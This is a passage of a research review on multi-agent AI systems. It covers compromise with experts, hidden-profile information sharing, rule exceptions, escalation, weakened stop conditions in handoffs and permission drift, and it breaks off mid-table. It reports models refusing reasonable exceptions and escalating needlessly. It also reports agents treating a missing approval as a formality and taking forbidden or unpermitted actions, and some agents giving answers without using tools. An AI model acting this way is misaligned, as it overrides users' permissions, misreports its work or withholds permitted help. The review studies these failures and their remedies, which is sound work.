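In one Moon Survival conversation, the expert declined to move a heating unit up the list, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that spacesuits control temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points, then proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro label such moves in 30 conversations per task to see how common they were. On Moon Survival and Student Body President, teams that compromised more fell further short of their expert's performance (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams that deferred more came closer to it. Lost at Sea showed the same tendency, but too weakly to rule out chance. An expert that argues badly could lead to both compromise and errors, so the correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors.

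Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages them to compromise, but they did not test this. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models also give in to their peers, which suggests that such training is not the whole explanation.

The shortfall grew with team size in tests with two, four and eight agents, whether or not the team knew who the expert was. This may be partly because a lone expert has half the votes in a team of two but only an eighth in a team of eight.

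Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. In another test, one agent received the worst possible ranking and an instruction to sabotage the team, and the team's performance hardly changed. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the group dilutes a saboteur's influence in the same way as an expert's. They ran only three trials per condition, and no agent in them had expert information, so they did not measure both effects in the same team. The explanation is plausible because experts and saboteurs can both firmly defend unusual answers, and they look much the same to an agent that can't check the ranking. A rule that makes agents defer to a named expert would protect the expert's knowledge, but it would also increase the damage if the system named the wrong agent.

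Human teams seem to make better use of a known expert than AI teams do. In earlier studies that Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams that knew who their best member was performed as well as that member. When nobody knew, they usually beat their average member but not their best, as the AI teams also did. Pappu and colleagues did not run human teams, so this compares experiments with different procedures.

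### Facts held by different members

Sometimes each member of a group has only part of the answer. Psychologists study this with tasks called hidden profiles. In these tasks, the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option, but the facts held by individual members together point to the right one. The group isn't told that its members have different facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of such studies, which found that human groups spent much more time on shared facts than on unshared ones and chose the right option less often than groups whose members all had all the facts.

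Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the design for AI agents. In one task, four village leaders must evacuate to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway. All four know the same seven facts, which make North Hill look worst: a mudslide has blocked its walking trails, and its school lacks privacy, while the other two towns have prepared accommodation. Each leader also has one private fact:

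- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. Each fact is easy to dismiss alone. A river below the bridge even sounds reassuring to someone who doesn't know about the dam.

Li and colleagues gave three tasks of this kind to groups of four people and groups of four GPT-4.1 agents. The table shows the share of members who chose correctly.

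| Group | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at using complete information but worse at gathering it through discussion. Discussion closed 54% of the performance gap between divided and complete information for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The human figures come from only 24 groups.

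Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. On average, groups with divided facts scored 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best group score, 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for a single agent with all the facts. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, had the widest gap between the two scores, at 75 points. Skill at solving the tasks alone did not reliably predict success in a group.

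These figures don't estimate how often divided information misleads agents in ordinary work. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those in which GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time without them. They also asked agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which leaves little room for facts that seem unimportant.

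Larger groups generally gained less from discussion. For GPT-4.1, the gain fell from 35 points with three agents to less than one point with seven. The decline was not steady. Most group sizes had only five to seven tasks, and the tasks differed between sizes.

### Getting the facts into the discussion

Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy on the three original tasks from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. Longer discussion did not reliably improve accuracy, which was 23% after 15 rounds and 13% after 20.

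Changing the procedure worked better. The table gives accuracy on 18 of the 65 tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80% | 73% |
| Software adds all of an agent's facts to its first message | 93% | 98% |

In the third procedure, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option may be wrong. It then summarises the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. For GPT-4.1, this procedure comes close to full disclosure, although the agents aren't told that their facts differ.

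The improvements may look larger than they would on the whole benchmark, because these 18 tasks seem to have been unusually hard for the two models. With ordinary discussion, the same models reached about 32% and 55% on all or most of the benchmark's tasks. The last two procedures still ended well above those scores. The near-perfect results with full disclosure show that the agents could combine the facts once they saw them, and that ordinary discussion went wrong because they often failed to bring those facts up.

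Adding an agent instructed to disagree can help one team and hurt another. It roughly doubled the accuracy of a GPT-4.1 group, from 23% to 49%, but reduced the accuracy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash group, which already did well on those tasks, from 89% to 31%.

### Results from newer models

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8, in August and September 2026. They used HiddenBench, two other benchmarks and a hidden-profile task of their own. In each round, they recorded an agent's public answer and asked it the same question in private. The private answer may not be what the model "believes", but a difference between the two answers shows that the agent is going along with the group.

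From these answers they estimated three rates. The withholding rate *c* is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. The internalisation rate *a* is how often an agent that does this also changes its private answer. The net correction rate *γ* is the rate at which agents facing dissent change from wrong to right, minus the rate at which they change from right to wrong. If almost everyone starts out wrong, the small minority with the right answer is multiplied each round by

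1 + (1 − *c*)*γ* − *ca*

The second term is growth from dissent that agents state openly, and the third is loss from agents that conform and then come to agree. The minority grows only if *c* is below

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, for example, the right answer can spread as long as agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If *a* rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

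As the model predicts, discussion helped less when *c* was further above *c*\*. This held on the hidden-profile task, HiddenBench and MedEInst (a set of medical cases), but the relation was unclear on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. When the researchers forced agents to always state the majority's answer, almost all the benefit of discussion disappeared. Of the four models, only GPT-4o-mini benefited from being forced to always state its private answer. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private.

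Telling newer models to speak up may achieve little. Models that reason before answering withheld their dissent less, but their private answers moved towards the majority more readily. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. GPT-4o-mini more often disclosed enough evidence to settle the question, but used that evidence less well. Switching off a model's reasoning increased the benefit of discussion.

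The formula includes only the agents' answers, not the facts behind them, and it underestimates how often a group recovers from a wrong majority. Groups recovered when agents revealed hidden clues, which fits Li and colleagues' results. Discussion still helped a good deal on HiddenBench, where a single clue can rule out an option, but much less on MedEInst, where even the crucial clue is weak compared with the case description that all the agents share.

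### Why nobody mentions the filters

The pump purchase from the opening section resembles a hidden profile. The €48,000 total points to the wrong answer, and no agent knows about both the filters and the €50,000 limit. The contract agent would see that the clause matters only if it knew that there is a limit, that the order is €2,000 below it, and that filters count towards it. The policy agent would ask about the clause only if it suspected that the contract commits the company to more than the price of the pumps.

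Leaving out the clause would also be harmless on most orders. On a €10,000 order with the same proportion of filters, the filters would add €1,500 and change nothing. An agent that has learned to keep its summaries short has little reason to include the clause.

Not all of Li and colleagues' remedies would transfer easily. An agent in the evacuation task can disclose its one private fact in a sentence, but a supplier's contract may have hundreds of provisions. If the contract agent is asked for one or two relevant facts, it has to guess which ones are relevant. Asking why the leading answer might be wrong looks more promising, because the question includes the decision the group is about to make. An agent asked to find a flaw in "no approval necessary" has a reason to look for other spending commitments. The contract agent in the original pipeline can't be asked this, because it finishes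 before the policy agent starts.

Mentioning the clause might not be enough either. Suppose the contract agent says the commitment is €55,200 and the other three agents still say it is €48,000. Averaging the four figures would give €49,800, just under the limit, and a vote would go three to one against asking for approval.

The policy agent also has to know whom to ask, and many tests make that easy. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) gives its agents a map of who is likely to know what, such as human resources for layoff policy. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) describes a harder test that splits knowledge among specialists without revealing who knows which fact. It found no similar design among the benchmarks it reviewed.

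### Direct tests in professional work

The expectation that agents will miss judgments that span several fields is mostly inferred from survival rankings, exam questions and puzzles. The most direct test comes from medicine and disaster response. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divided the facts of patient cases among agents by type of clinical information and compared the results with those from a complete record. The figures are for GPT-4o given only reliable facts.

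| Type of case | Accuracy, complete record | Accuracy, divided facts | Loss in the agents' shared record |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Shared facts are enough to answer | 94.3% | 87.8% | 34% |
| Private facts are also necessary | 91.0% | 79.7% | 34% |

Dividing the facts reduced accuracy by 7 to 11 points, far less than in HiddenBench, whose tasks are designed to lead groups to a wrong answer. It did more damage to the agents' shared record of the case. When Wan and colleagues had agents reconstruct all the facts, dividing those facts lowered the score for completeness and accuracy by about a third. Agents could often answer the question without the missing facts, but they might need them for a later question.

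Wan and colleagues also saw this effect with false information. They asked for a broader clinical plan in 100 cases where the answer was right but the record still contained planted errors. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the reliable record, though some of those differences may be ordinary variation between plans.

The disaster-response cases come closer to work that spans fields, because they divide the facts among bodies such as emergency services, hospitals, transport authorities and local government. GPT-5 scored 89% with the complete record and 68% in a group, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 82% and 56%. The group runs also contained planted false evidence, so the drop can't be attributed to dividing the facts alone. Checking the agents' evidence against one another's before merging it raised the group scores to 81% for GPT-5 and 65% for Gemini.

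The agents in each group are given different facts, but they are all the same model, with the same general knowledge of medicine. The experiments therefore don't test whether a model strong in one field can explain its concerns to a model strong in another.

Medical systems also outvote correct specialists. According to *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), Gu and colleagues audited 3,600 medical cases in six multi-agent frameworks and found that groups suppressed a correct minority opinion in 24% to 38% of cases. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes one such failure, in which agents had to decide whether a scan showed enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The coordinating agent noted that its three advisers disagreed and that imaging expertise was relevant, but it chose the wrong answer because two of the three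 supported it, and no agent looked at the image again.

Unlike a fixed group of agents, a hospital team can also add specialists during a case. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) points out that doctors often discover which specialists they need only as they discuss the case, for example when a laboratory result raises a new possibility. A fixed group may have no agent that knows the relevant field.

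No published experiment in law, finance or engineering appears to compare how agents handle the same professional case when the facts are divided among them and when they are not. Some business simulations come close. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), a chief executive agent weighs advice from finance, technology, operations and marketing agents that each have different private information. The advisers don't talk to one another, so the simulation tests how advice is combined but not how agents draw out facts from each other. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) simulates 11 agents across six company departments carrying out procedures and deciding on approvals. It leaves out informal communication and incomplete records, which could make the problem better or worse in a real company.

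One small study found a slight advantage in dividing expertise by field. Yamamoto, Iida and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Knowledge Integration in Multi-Agent Systems for Content Inference*, had GPT-4o-mini agents guess a research paper's abstract from its title. Agents that each searched the papers of one relevant field and then talked freely scored 0.588 for similarity to the real abstract, compared with 0.552 for a single agent that searched all the relevant fields. However, a text can closely resemble an abstract and still get an important fact wrong.

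## Experiments on exceptions and stop conditions

An agent can have all the relevant facts and still mishandle an exception. Someone has to notice that the case is unusual, decide whether to relax the rule or stop the work, and tell the agent that acts. In the pump purchase, the contract agent would have to notice that the filter clause is unusual. Someone would then have to conclude that the order must wait for the finance director, and the order agent would have to receive that conclusion and understand it as a reason not to send the order.

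Models from 2024 and 2025 refused reasonable exceptions much more often than people did. Newer models do well when a profession's written rules spell out the exception, but there is less evidence on exceptions that no rule mentions. Agents can also fail to pass on a correct judgment. In one experiment, a reviewer always found the unmet requirement, but after one kind of handoff the next agent took the forbidden action 61% of the time.

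### Noticing an unusual case

Direct tests of whether models notice exceptions are small. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model checked 11 loan applications against 36 rules each. The applications contained 13 known departures from the lender's policy, and the model flagged 11 of them. In one of the two misses, it recognised the departure but marked the rule as met because the application already mentioned the problem. It also found departures that nobody had marked, such as missing collateral, and wrongly flagged some rules. When it reported missing information, it was usually because of a reference to another document that it couldn't open.

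That model had a list of rules to check, but the contract agent in the pump purchase has no list that would point it to the filters.

Agents also have to notice when a tool has failed. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used software placed between agents and their tools to delay, block or alter the tools' results. They based the mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 open-source projects. About 71% of the faults were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed results with no error message, and 10% were delays or missing responses. Most were permanent, so retrying would not help.

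The experiment combined 25 tasks, two models, three agent frameworks, three conditions and three repetitions, for a total of 1,350 runs, a third of them with faults. Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, although the agents still finished more than 90% of the runs. A low score doesn't always mean that an agent behaved badly, because a permanent fault can make a task impossible, and an agent that honestly reported this would probably score low too.

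The model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its normal score than the one with 20 billion, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either. The framework seemed to matter more, but the frameworks also made different numbers of tool calls and so were exposed to different numbers of faults.

In 6% of the runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer with little sign of having used suitable tools. This happened almost as often in runs without faults, so faults were not the main cause. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.3 for task completion but 1.2 for tool use. Iannillo and colleagues tested only single agents, but in a pipeline the next agent would receive such an answer with no indication that it had been produced without tools.

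### Sorting technical exceptions into types

Software can respond to a technical exception in a fixed way once it has identified the type. In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 studies and listed 36 types of exception in 12 parts of an agent system, including its goal, its memory, its tools and the other agents it works with. Their framework has 48 response patterns. Each combines an immediate step (such as retrying), a decision to continue, skip or abort, and a way to repair any damage. If the response fails, the framework passes the problem to a person, another agent or a backup program.

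The list uses "exception" as programmers do, to mean anything that disrupts a run. It has no entry for a business rule that fits a case badly. The entry closest to the pump purchase is "missing information" from another agent.

The researchers tested the framework on one staged case. They asked AutoPR, an agent that edits software projects on the website GitHub, to add a reviewer to a proposed change. AutoPR planned to do this by editing a protected file, and GitHub rejected the edit. Retrying could not help, so the researchers traced the rejection back to the plan and asked for a new plan that did not edit the file. They monitored AutoPR by reading logs by hand, and they simulated the recovery run. The new plan put a review request in a text file, which is weaker than assigning a reviewer. GitHub also returned a clear error message, whereas a silent failure would give the software nothing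 to classify.

### Judging whether a rule should bend

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) compared the judgment of 13 models with that of 303 people in the United States. Each of its ten scenarios has a rule and a case that breaks the rule to one of six degrees. In one, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, but the customer's shirt arrived torn. About 73% of people would accept the return, while the models refused most of the time. In another, a friend has set a limit of $10 for flour, and the cheapest bag costs $10.01, which 92% of people would buy.

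People also considered how far a case broke the rule. When a pizza shop delivered only within 10 miles, 91% refused an order from 25 miles away, but only 40% refused one from 10.01 miles away. The models mostly refused in both cases. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and degree of violation, than Claude models in 58, than Llama models in 55 and than Gemini models in 48.

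Telling models to reason from an ethical theory changed little, because they found reasons within each theory to refuse. Step-by-step reasoning cut the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate and people's from 45 to 41 percentage points. Further training on people's answers narrowed the gap more. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

| Further training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
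| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| People's answers and explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers and explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Training on answers with explanations helped GPT-4o more than training on plain answers, even though it used only 50 examples per scenario rather than 303. For Gemini, plain answers worked slightly better. The GPT-4o comparison is rough because OpenAI's training service rejected many of the data sets, leaving four scenarios for plain answers and five for explanations. Gemini's surprisingly good result on other scenarios may partly reflect averaging over ten trained models, which can even out their errors.

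When DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues shuffled the six degrees of violation, the trained models' answers matched people's answers less closely than they did with the degrees in their true order. The models had therefore learned to do more than say yes.

Agreement with people is an imperfect measure of good judgment. The participants were members of the public, and a professional loan officer or welfare counsellor might have good reasons to be stricter. The models also had to answer yes or no, so they couldn't ask the friend about the extra cent. Strictness is usually right for a stop condition such as the finance director's approval, because a policy agent that let through an order €10 over the limit would be taking a decision that belongs to the director.

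### What newer models do

In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and several older ones, on professional rules about honesty, confidentiality and autonomy. Of the 107 scenarios, 80 concern the ordinary rule, three a borderline case and 24 a documented exception, such as allowing doctors to withhold information if telling the patient would cause serious harm. On average, the models' choices matched the professional rules 95.9% of the time. They made few mistakes on exceptions, but they more often followed a rule when an exception applied than invoked an exception that didn't.

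A model that applies a documented exception is still following a written rule, but the shirt company's policy doesn't mention shirts that arrive torn. The high score therefore doesn't show that newer models bend rules as people do. Related evidence from *Fair Like Us?* (2026) suggests that some rigidity remains. Models almost always accepted divisions of goods that met a strict standard of fairness and almost never accepted those that met only a looser one, while people's answers were more graded.

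Models were also sensitive to how serious a case seemed. In a second set of scenarios, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi changed the stakes without changing which rule applied. Accuracy was 93.7% when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low. Llama 3.1 70B met doctors' duty of honesty in every high-stakes run but in only 9% of the low-stakes ones. But on medical confidentiality, 10 of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high, because they tended to disclose information that the rule still protected. An agent that reads only a summary depends on the summary's writer to convey the stakes, so a change of tone could change its decision.

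No professional checked the scenarios, and the three models that scored the answers were also among the 12 tested. The average score was similar, from 93% to 97%, whichever of the three was used as the only judge.

### Deciding when to ask a person

An agent that is unsure can escalate, which means passing the decision to a person. Suppose that the person's time costs *c*ₗ, a wrong action costs *c*ᵥᵥ, and the agent is right with probability *p*. Acting then costs (1 − *p*)*c*ᵥᵥ on average, so the agent should escalate if

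*p* < 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*ᵥᵥ

If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to make predictions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, offensive comments and film preferences, and to choose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it. Before each prediction, the models learned how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

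This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so by this estimate they would usually escalate even when a prediction was certain to be correct. The models were not told how bad a wrong action was compared with escalating, so no single threshold was correct in these runs. If a wrong action were four times as bad as escalating, the correct threshold would be 75%. GPT-5-mini would then often act when it should escalate, and GPT-5-nano would tend to escalate needlessly when its accuracy was between 75% and 91%.

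Without an accuracy figure, the models made choices that implied overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Giving GPT-5-mini the relative costs and more time to reason raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation raised its share to practically 100%, even on a task left out of the training. When that model had no accuracy figure, however, it made one up, and its share fell to about 84%.

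An agent at work often has no such accuracy figure, and a figure for a whole class of cases can mislead it about an exception. If the policy agent is right on 98% of orders, that figure gives it no reason to ask about the order with the filters.

Needless escalations also add up along a chain. If each of ten agents needlessly escalated 5% of cases, independently of the others, about 40% of cases would reach a person at least once. A company might respond by making its agents less cautious, but they could then miss real exceptions.

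*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer service agent that triages customers in distress. In its developers' own tests, more than 90% of the agent's transfers were appropriate, and it made more than 90% of the transfers it should have made. In a field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) compared chats that a person took over from an AI agent with similar chats that people handled from the start. When the agent had reached its technical limits, the chats took 19% longer, with no measurable loss of quality. When the customer had already become upset, they took 41% longer, and the person was much less able to restore quality. Late escalation can therefore reduce the quality of service as well as take more of the person's time.

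### How a stop condition becomes a caveat

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied what happens after an agent makes the right judgment. In one of their invented tasks, a company wants to send out a redacted vendor summary before a deadline, but the required security review has not been approved. A reviewer with the full record identifies the problem. A separate model call then writes a handoff. An executor sees the handoff but not the full policy, and chooses an action from a list. The reviewer was right in all 1,296 episodes, so any loss of that judgment happened after the review.

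In the vendor case, the loss happened even though the handoff mentioned the missing approval. The handoff's writer called the approval a formality that should not delay the work. The executor acknowledged that it was missing, then asked to send the summary anyway.

Sun and colleagues say a handoff deactivates a stop condition if it no longer makes the action depend on meeting the requirement. The writer may have turned the requirement into a caveat, postponed it, left it out, or dropped details that the next agent needs to act on it. Deactivation describes the handoff, so a stop condition can be deactivated even if the executor then behaves well.

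The researchers had models write handoffs in several ways that might weaken a stop condition. In ownership deferral, the writer leaves the missing approval for an unnamed person or agent to sort out later. In multihop compression, the handoff goes through a series of summaries.

| What the handoff did with the stop condition | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Stated it in full | 0% | 0% |
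| Left it for someone later (ownership deferral) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it repeatedly (multihop compression) | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeatedly presented it as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Set it beside an earlier approval or similar case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Summarised it but kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |

Multihop compression damaged more handoffs than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. One plausible reason is that a sparse summary does little to encourage the executor to proceed, while deferral can suggest that someone else is handling the matter. Compression lost the approver's name in 89% of cases, so even a cautious executor might not know whom to ask. The reviewer here had already stated the requirement correctly, whereas the relays of learned rules in Liu's experiment lost facts that no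 writer had yet understood.

### Repairing the record or checking before acting

Sun and colleagues then compared two remedies on the same 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. They gave each handoff to two executor set-ups, for 128 runs per condition. The first remedy restored four fields to the handoff: the instruction to stop, the unmet requirement, who can settle it, and what to do in the meantime. The second left the handoff unchanged and told the executor to check for authorization before acting.

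| Remedy | Executor recognised the stop condition | Forbidden action | Handoffs still deactivated |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 6% to 7% | 85.2% | 95.3% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Authorization check | 77.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |

Restoring the fields worked because the executor was instructed to obey an explicit stop but to proceed despite a caveat. The repair turned the caveat back into a stop and replaced the recommended action with a safe one. Most of the effect came from the instruction to stop, since an executor can know that an approval is missing without concluding that it has to wait. In a related test, restoring that instruction alone cut forbidden actions from 81% to zero, while restoring only the unmet requirement cut them to 73%.

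The authorization check made the executor look for a permission that wasn't there, and stricter versions of the check cut forbidden actions to zero. But the check did not change the handoff, so another agent that used the same record without the check could again treat the approval as a formality. A system that reuses its records therefore has reason to use both remedies.

The rates do not measure how often agents weaken stop conditions in ordinary work. The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of actions, and the researchers designed the pressures that weakened the handoffs. In multihop compression and the other multi-step conditions, a single model response simulated the whole series of handoffs. The rule that caveats don't block action also made a softened stop condition more dangerous than it would be with a more cautious executor.

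Tests in two real frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, showed a similar pattern but included only eight episodes per condition in each framework. Models also differed widely. Across all conditions in the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning did so in 58% of episodes.

### Permission lost between separate agents

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for when a safety requirement remains in a prompt or summary but no longer governs what agents do. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a version of it with separate agents and real handoffs. In each of their 600 office tasks, a user asks the agents to do some preparation but withholds permission for certain actions. For example, the agents may check vendor payments and prepare a batch, but may not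 pay anyone until the user approves. The payment tool is available throughout, and nobody tries to trick the agents into using it.

A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. Systems with supervising agents did so in 11.7% of tasks overall, and the rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. Adding levels also added agents, handoffs and tool calls, so the number of levels may not be the only cause. Networks of peers took a reserved action in 0.7% of tasks, but they completed all the required work in 86% of tasks, compared with 97% for the supervised systems.

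The rate of reserved actions also depended on the mix of models. A team with a strong lead agent and weaker workers took them in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for a team made up entirely of the strong model, a difference that testing the lead agent alone would not have revealed.

Xu and colleagues also compared two safeguards. The first checked every action against the user's original request. It reduced unauthorized actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The second passed a record of permissions down the chain, which each agent could narrow but not widen. It blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary tool calls and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. Like the first safeguard, the full repair in the experiment by Sun and colleagues used the source record rather than the handoff.

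### Who meets the exception and who can settle it

Chains of agents can easily mishandle exceptions because the agent that meets an exception often lacks the authority or context to settle it. The agent or person with both may see only a summary that leaves the exception out. In the pump purchase, the contract agent couldn't approve the extra spending even if it knew about the limit. The finance director could, but nothing in the pipeline's records shows that approval is needed.

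The safeguards above would catch the missing approval only if they used the right documents. The order matches the user's request for 40 pumps, so comparing the two would reveal no error. Someone could restore the four fields only after finding the stop condition, which no agent did. An authorization check could work if the order agent had to compare the company's full commitment under the contract with the purchasing policy, but not if it accepted the policy agent's result as proof.

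Asking a person has the same weakness. Suppose the policy agent notices that €48,000 is close to the limit and asks the director whether to proceed. If the agent sends only the price and quantity, the director will probably multiply them, get the same total and approve the order. To give a better answer, the director needs the contract, or at least the clause about the filters.

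## Comparisons of pipelines, orchestrators and peer meshes

In experiments that compared different arrangements of agents on the same tasks, no arrangement performed best on all of them. Teams did much better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents can pursue several lines of research at once, but much worse at a planning game in which each step depends on the one before. Extra links between agents help in some experiments and hurt in others. They let a group outvote scattered mistakes, but they can also spread a well-connected agent's mistake to the rest.

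### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, an orchestrator with workers, peers that debate, and a hybrid of the last two. All five had the same tools and task instructions. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four benchmarks, and eight of those models on two more, for 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The table gives average success rates on five of the benchmarks.

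| Task | Single agent | Orchestrator | Peers | Independent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office software | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Software engineering | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Planning game | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, single agents succeeded 34% of the time, independent agents 35% and orchestrated teams 28%.

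Kim and colleagues report relative changes ranging from +80.8% to −70.0%. The largest gain was with an orchestrator in financial analysis, where results rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The largest loss was with independent agents in the planning game, where results fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change over all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

Differences of a few percentage points mean little. The software engineering and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, so the success rate for any one combination is uncertain by about 20 points either way. Averaging over eight models reduces this uncertainty less than it otherwise would, because all eight did the same 20 tasks.

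The comparison may also be uneven. Kim and colleagues capped the total number of steps for each system and say that they matched the systems for tokens. But they report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for orchestrated teams, although the two had almost the same average success rate. That implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, extra computation may explain some of the teams' gain in financial analysis, and their losses in the planning game look even worse because they occurred despite the extra computation.

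### Three agents to build a wall

The planning game takes place in Minecraft, where players combine materials into objects. A single agent needed three steps to make a diorite wall. It looked up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern), moved the diorite to the crafting grid, and crafted the wall.

An orchestrated team split this job among three agents. One researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, and a third did the crafting. Looking up a recipe takes a single instant call, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. The team still used part of its budget to write, send and read messages about the other two jobs.

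Splitting the job also creates handoffs that the single agent didn't need. If the first agent reports that a wall takes six blocks but leaves out the pattern, the crafting agent must look up the recipe again or guess. Since each step changes what the next one has to work with, the agents can't save time by working in parallel.

Financial analysis divides more naturally into separate tasks. A single agent searched one query at a time, starting with news about a merger and then company filings, and didn't cover enough ground. In the orchestrated team, one agent studied regulation and news, another the filings, and a third the effects on operations. None of them needed the others' results to do its work, and the orchestrator combined everything at the end.

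A task can seem as easy to divide as the financial one but have steps that depend on each other, as the crafting one does. In the pump purchase, nobody can apply the policy correctly until the contract agent has worked out the full commitment, even though contract, price and policy look like separate jobs.

### What "17.2×" measures

Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, where a single agent counts as 1. This cannot mean that independent agents fail 17.2 times as often. Single agents in the study failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. A ratio of 17.2 would be possible only if single agents failed less than 6% of the time.

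The table sets the amplification figures beside failure rates calculated from the published success rates.

| Arrangement | Error amplification | Failure rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Peers | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

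Kim and colleagues put the average ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than their reported success rates imply, but the ratio varies widely between tasks. In the planning game, independent agents failed 1.9 times as often as a single agent, while in financial analysis, orchestrated teams failed 0.57 times as often.

The amplification figure is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces. It is hard to interpret. Independent agents have the highest figure, although they do not coordinate and Kim and colleagues give their rate of coordination failures as zero. The figure also can't be a multiple of total work, because independent teams took only 58% more turns than a single agent. It doesn't track success closely either. Peers had a higher amplification than orchestrated teams but failed slightly less often.

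Rates for particular kinds of error say more about what an orchestrator does.

| Kind of error | Single agent | Independent | Peers | Orchestrator |
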